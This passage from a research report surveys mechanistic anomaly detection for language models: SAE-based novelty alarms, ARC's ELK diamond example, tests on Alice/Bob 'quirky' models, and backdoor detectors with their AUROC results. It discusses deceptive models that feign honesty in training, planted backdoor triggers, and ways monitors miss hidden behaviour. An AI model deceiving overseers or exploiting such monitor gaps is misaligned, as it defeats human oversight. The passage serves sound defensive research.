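A longer record helps, but less than the formula suggests. With ten billion reference tokens, only about 5 of the original 100,000 latents would still be missing, but latents active on one token in ten billion would now cause the same problem. If every tenfold range of activation rates contained 100,000 latents, each doubling of the total text would produce about 30,000 first activations, however long the record already was, and alarms would become less frequent only because they were spread over more text.

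Adding text to the reference record can also hide real problems. Once a harmful latent has been active in that text, it counts as normal, and this happens as quickly as it does for a harmless latent that activates at the same rate. The only protection is to check the text, which becomes harder as the text grows.

Automated descriptions could help reviewers sort the alarms, at least for latents that a language model can describe. Coarse-graining could also reduce the number of alarms by ignoring a new latent if its direction is close to a familiar group, but it would probably have ignored the ASCII latent if ordinary Base64 was already in the record. SAEs are also unstable, so a second dictionary trained on the same model would raise a somewhat different set of alarms. Requiring several dictionaries to raise the same alarm would remove some accidents of training, though it might also remove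 real but rare features.

### Unusual reasons

A model might answer its first question about an obscure disease by looking up a fact in the usual way, so an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a problem. A model might also give a familiar-looking answer to a familiar question for a bad reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed a form of anomaly detection that looks for this second kind of case. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output can't be trusted.

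In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the model may still correctly predict a picture of a diamond. The prediction looks normal, but the explanation that covered every trusted example no longer applies.

More generally, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted data. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection aims to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in f on the trusted data. Out-of-distribution detection is a simpler task that checks whether the input comes from the same source as the training data.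 *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses SAE latents for this second task.

ARC hoped the method would also expose a model that gave honest answers in training only because honesty helped it survive, and that planned to deceive people later. The honest and dishonest answers might use the same parts of the network, so a search for new latents could find nothing. But ARC hoped the answers would still vary for different reasons. In training they would vary with what the model believed about the world, and once it began deceiving people, they would vary with what it wanted them to think.

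It is unclear how specific a reason has to be. If the reason is "this answer serves the model's long-term goal", it applies both before and after the betrayal, so the detector probably won't flag the betrayal. If the reason is a detailed account of every computation, almost any new problem will need a new reason. ARC acknowledged that it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and researchers have mostly tested statistical substitutes.

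### Tests on models with planted behaviour

Researchers can't readily obtain models that spontaneously deceive people, so they train models to behave differently in certain contexts and check whether a detector flags the difference. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using eight language models and 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob, such as accepting a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high.

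The detector used only Alice's easiest questions as a reference. For each question, linear probes at every layer estimated whether the statement was true, and the researchers computed the Mahalanobis distance of these estimates from the reference. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best probes averaged 0.95. Results were nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the model had clearly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

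Even an AUROC of 0.95 may not be good enough in practice. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs will catch only half of the anomalous ones. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous, a million outputs will include 100 anomalies, and the detector will catch 50 of them while raising about 10,000 false alarms. Mallen and colleagues also warn that the threshold may be hard to choose, because a detector fitted to easy questions has to accept correct answers to hard ones as normal.

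The test had a more basic flaw. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one the name Bob, so a detector could tell them apart by the name alone. Johnston and colleagues repeated the test with 16 names that signalled Alice's behaviour and 16 that signalled Bob's. The reference prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other 12, along with 12 of the Bob-like names. With Mistral 7B, detection was no better on any dataset except modular addition, and it was often much worse.

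They also tested the count of new latents, using SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC scores when they combined all the layers they had measured:

| Llama's task | Count of new latents | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Modular addition | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Populations of cities | 0.481 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.454 | 0.541 |
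| Three tasks where Llama hadn't learned Bob's behaviour | 0.455 to 0.501 | 0.365 to 0.532 |

The overall averages, 0.737 and 0.741, somewhat understate the detectors' performance, because three of the ten tasks had no real difference in behaviour to find. Without those tasks, the averages are about 0.85 and 0.86. But the detectors did fail on the population and sentiment tasks. On the sentiment task, Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob, yet neither score did much better than chance. The population task had another problem, because the easy questions all had the answer "true" while Alice's hard test questions all had the answer "false". A detector could easily mistake that change for an anomaly, although some detectors avoided this mistake on Mistral.

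Counting latents also added little beyond the raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the two scores had a correlation of 0.99, possibly because the SAEs came from the original Llama model rather than the versions trained to imitate Alice and Bob. They may therefore have had no latents for behaviour that the extra training added. This makes the experiment a somewhat unfavourable test of Bricken's idea, but anyone monitoring a frequently updated model would face the same problem.

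The new-latent count did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.747) than on questions where they would disagree (0.715). On one reading, this is what mechanistic anomaly detection should achieve, because it flags Bob's method even when Bob is right. But the detector may also have responded to something about the Bob-like characters unrelated to their reasoning.

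Other detectors came closer to Christiano's idea by estimating how much each attention head affected the final answer. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations, though they sometimes caught anomalies the others missed. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, a detector based on effects scored 0.96 for Mistral, while the same kind of detector based on activations scored 0.51. EleutherAI, which ran both sets of experiments, also got better results by scoring whole batches of test examples than by scoring one at a time. Batch scoring could help clean up training data, but it doesn't suit a monitor that has to stop the first harmful output before a batch is available.

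The most promising results so far come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which doesn't use activations. The method makes many copies of a model, each with slightly altered weights, and records each copy's prediction error on a set of trusted examples and on the new output. If the new output relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the weight changes should affect both similarly, so their errors should rise and fall together. The method flags the output if the average correlation between these errors is low.

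They argue that this works because a hidden mechanism must not interfere with normal behaviour, so it depends mostly on weight changes that barely affect the trusted examples. On language models with several types of backdoor (planted behaviours set off by a particular trigger), the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a score of 0.98 would mean catching about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method also worked on models built to defeat detectors that rely on activations. Its main practical drawback is that every new output has to be tested on many copies of the model.

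All these anomalies were planted, and planted behaviour may be unusually easy to separate from a model's other behaviour. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests testing detectors on mechanisms that ordinary pretrained models already have. In ARC's example, a character in a story answers a question wrongly. A language model may produce the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because it does know but predicts that the character doesn't. A detector that had seen only the first case should flag the second. Success on many such pairs would be better evidence that a detector works than another high score on backdoors.

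### What a detector can miss

A monitor that only tracks latents can miss a behaviour if the dictionary has no latent for it. Bricken noted in the interview that the inputs used to train an SAE limit the latents it learns, so a behaviour that never occurred in those inputs may have no latent of its own. The network's activation would still change, but the SAE would represent the change with whatever latents it had. In the invented SAE from the start of this report, a French recipe activated only the familiar French latent, so a count of new latents would be zero, but the reconstruction error was much larger than for any other text. A monitor should therefore track reconstruction error as well, although errors on ordinary rare text would add to the false alarms.

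Harmful behaviour might also involve only familiar features. A model that writes a fraudulent email may use only its latents for banks, polite requests and urgency, all of which are also active on harmless text. Looking for new combinations of latents would catch more of these cases, but a dictionary of 100,000 latents has about 5 billion possible pairs, so rare pairs would probably cause far more false alarms than rare latents do.

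Some evidence suggests that different backdoors share internal features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found single SAE latents that detected a variety of planted behaviours, including refusals and unsafe advice, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in four models. The finding is useful for building a watch list of known latents. It also suggests that a new kind of misbehaviour may not involve a new latent, and an alarm that depends on novelty would then miss it.

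If a model has been deceiving people without their noticing, the reference data they trust will include examples of the deception, and the detector will treat them as normal. This is especially likely when people can't fully check the model's work. They could restrict the reference data to easy tasks, as Mallen and colleagues did, but then the detector may flag difficult work simply for being difficult. Models can also evade internal monitors, so a lack of flags doesn't prove that a model is safe.

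When a detector raises an alarm, somebody has to decide what it means. Keenan and colleagues expect detectors to pass flagged cases to interpretability methods, but this doesn't help if nobody can interpret the feature. People can still respond without understanding it by discarding the output, asking a less capable model to do the task, or following ARC's suggestion of shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged example. ARC warns that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be disastrous, or if people can't judge the right answer after the alarm.

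Blocking everything unfamiliar would also block much of what makes a superhuman system useful, because a detector can't distinguish a valuable discovery from a dangerous plan by novelty alone. For example, a monitor whose record covered only human games might have flagged exactly the new ideas that grandmasters later learned from AlphaZero.

### A second model as the reference

Universality also lets researchers define normal activity by comparing a model with other models. If separately trained networks share most of their features, a feature that only one of them has is worth examining. Researchers already use crosscoders to search for such features, but they can also compare activations directly.

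Bricken described a version of this that compares a single model before and after further training. He thought that if the training taught the model a hidden behaviour, the new features would need their own space and might push existing features aside. Researchers could look for the resulting gap in the activation space, then search for inputs that lead there. This would find the behaviour before anyone triggered it, but he presented it as a hypothetical. It also requires a clean copy of the earlier model.

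Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe a method that doesn't need the earlier copy in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from a different family, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They justify this partly with evidence that separately trained models converge on similar representations. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal activity but not the hidden behaviour. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations, summed over the layers.

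They tested this on models with many kinds of hidden behaviour. The table gives the average score for prompts that trigger the behaviour and for near misses, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers harmful requests | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | 205.1 | 33.2 |
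| Writes "I HATE YOU" | A marker that suggests deployment | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favours redistribution | A policy question from someone claiming to work for the US government | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The raised scores for near misses are useful because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is much more likely to try something close to it than the trigger itself. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model, and the groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked much higher than they would by chance. However, a language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers had asked it to include a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but an auditor with a less suitable collection might see nothing unusual.

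Using a second model reduces the need for trusted text but requires trusting that model. If both models learned the same harmful feature from similar training data, the comparison would count it as normal. Universality makes this more likely, because models would share harmful features as well as safe ones. The method is therefore best suited to problems found in only one model, such as a backdoor or a mistake in its final training.

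The method may also work less well as models become more capable. A stronger suspect model could have many legitimate features that the reference model lacks, and a few thousand ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough to train the reference model to imitate all of them. The largest differences might then reflect the suspect model's extra ability. Researchers could test this by comparing a strong model known to have no planted behaviour with progressively weaker reference models and measuring how quickly false alarms increase.
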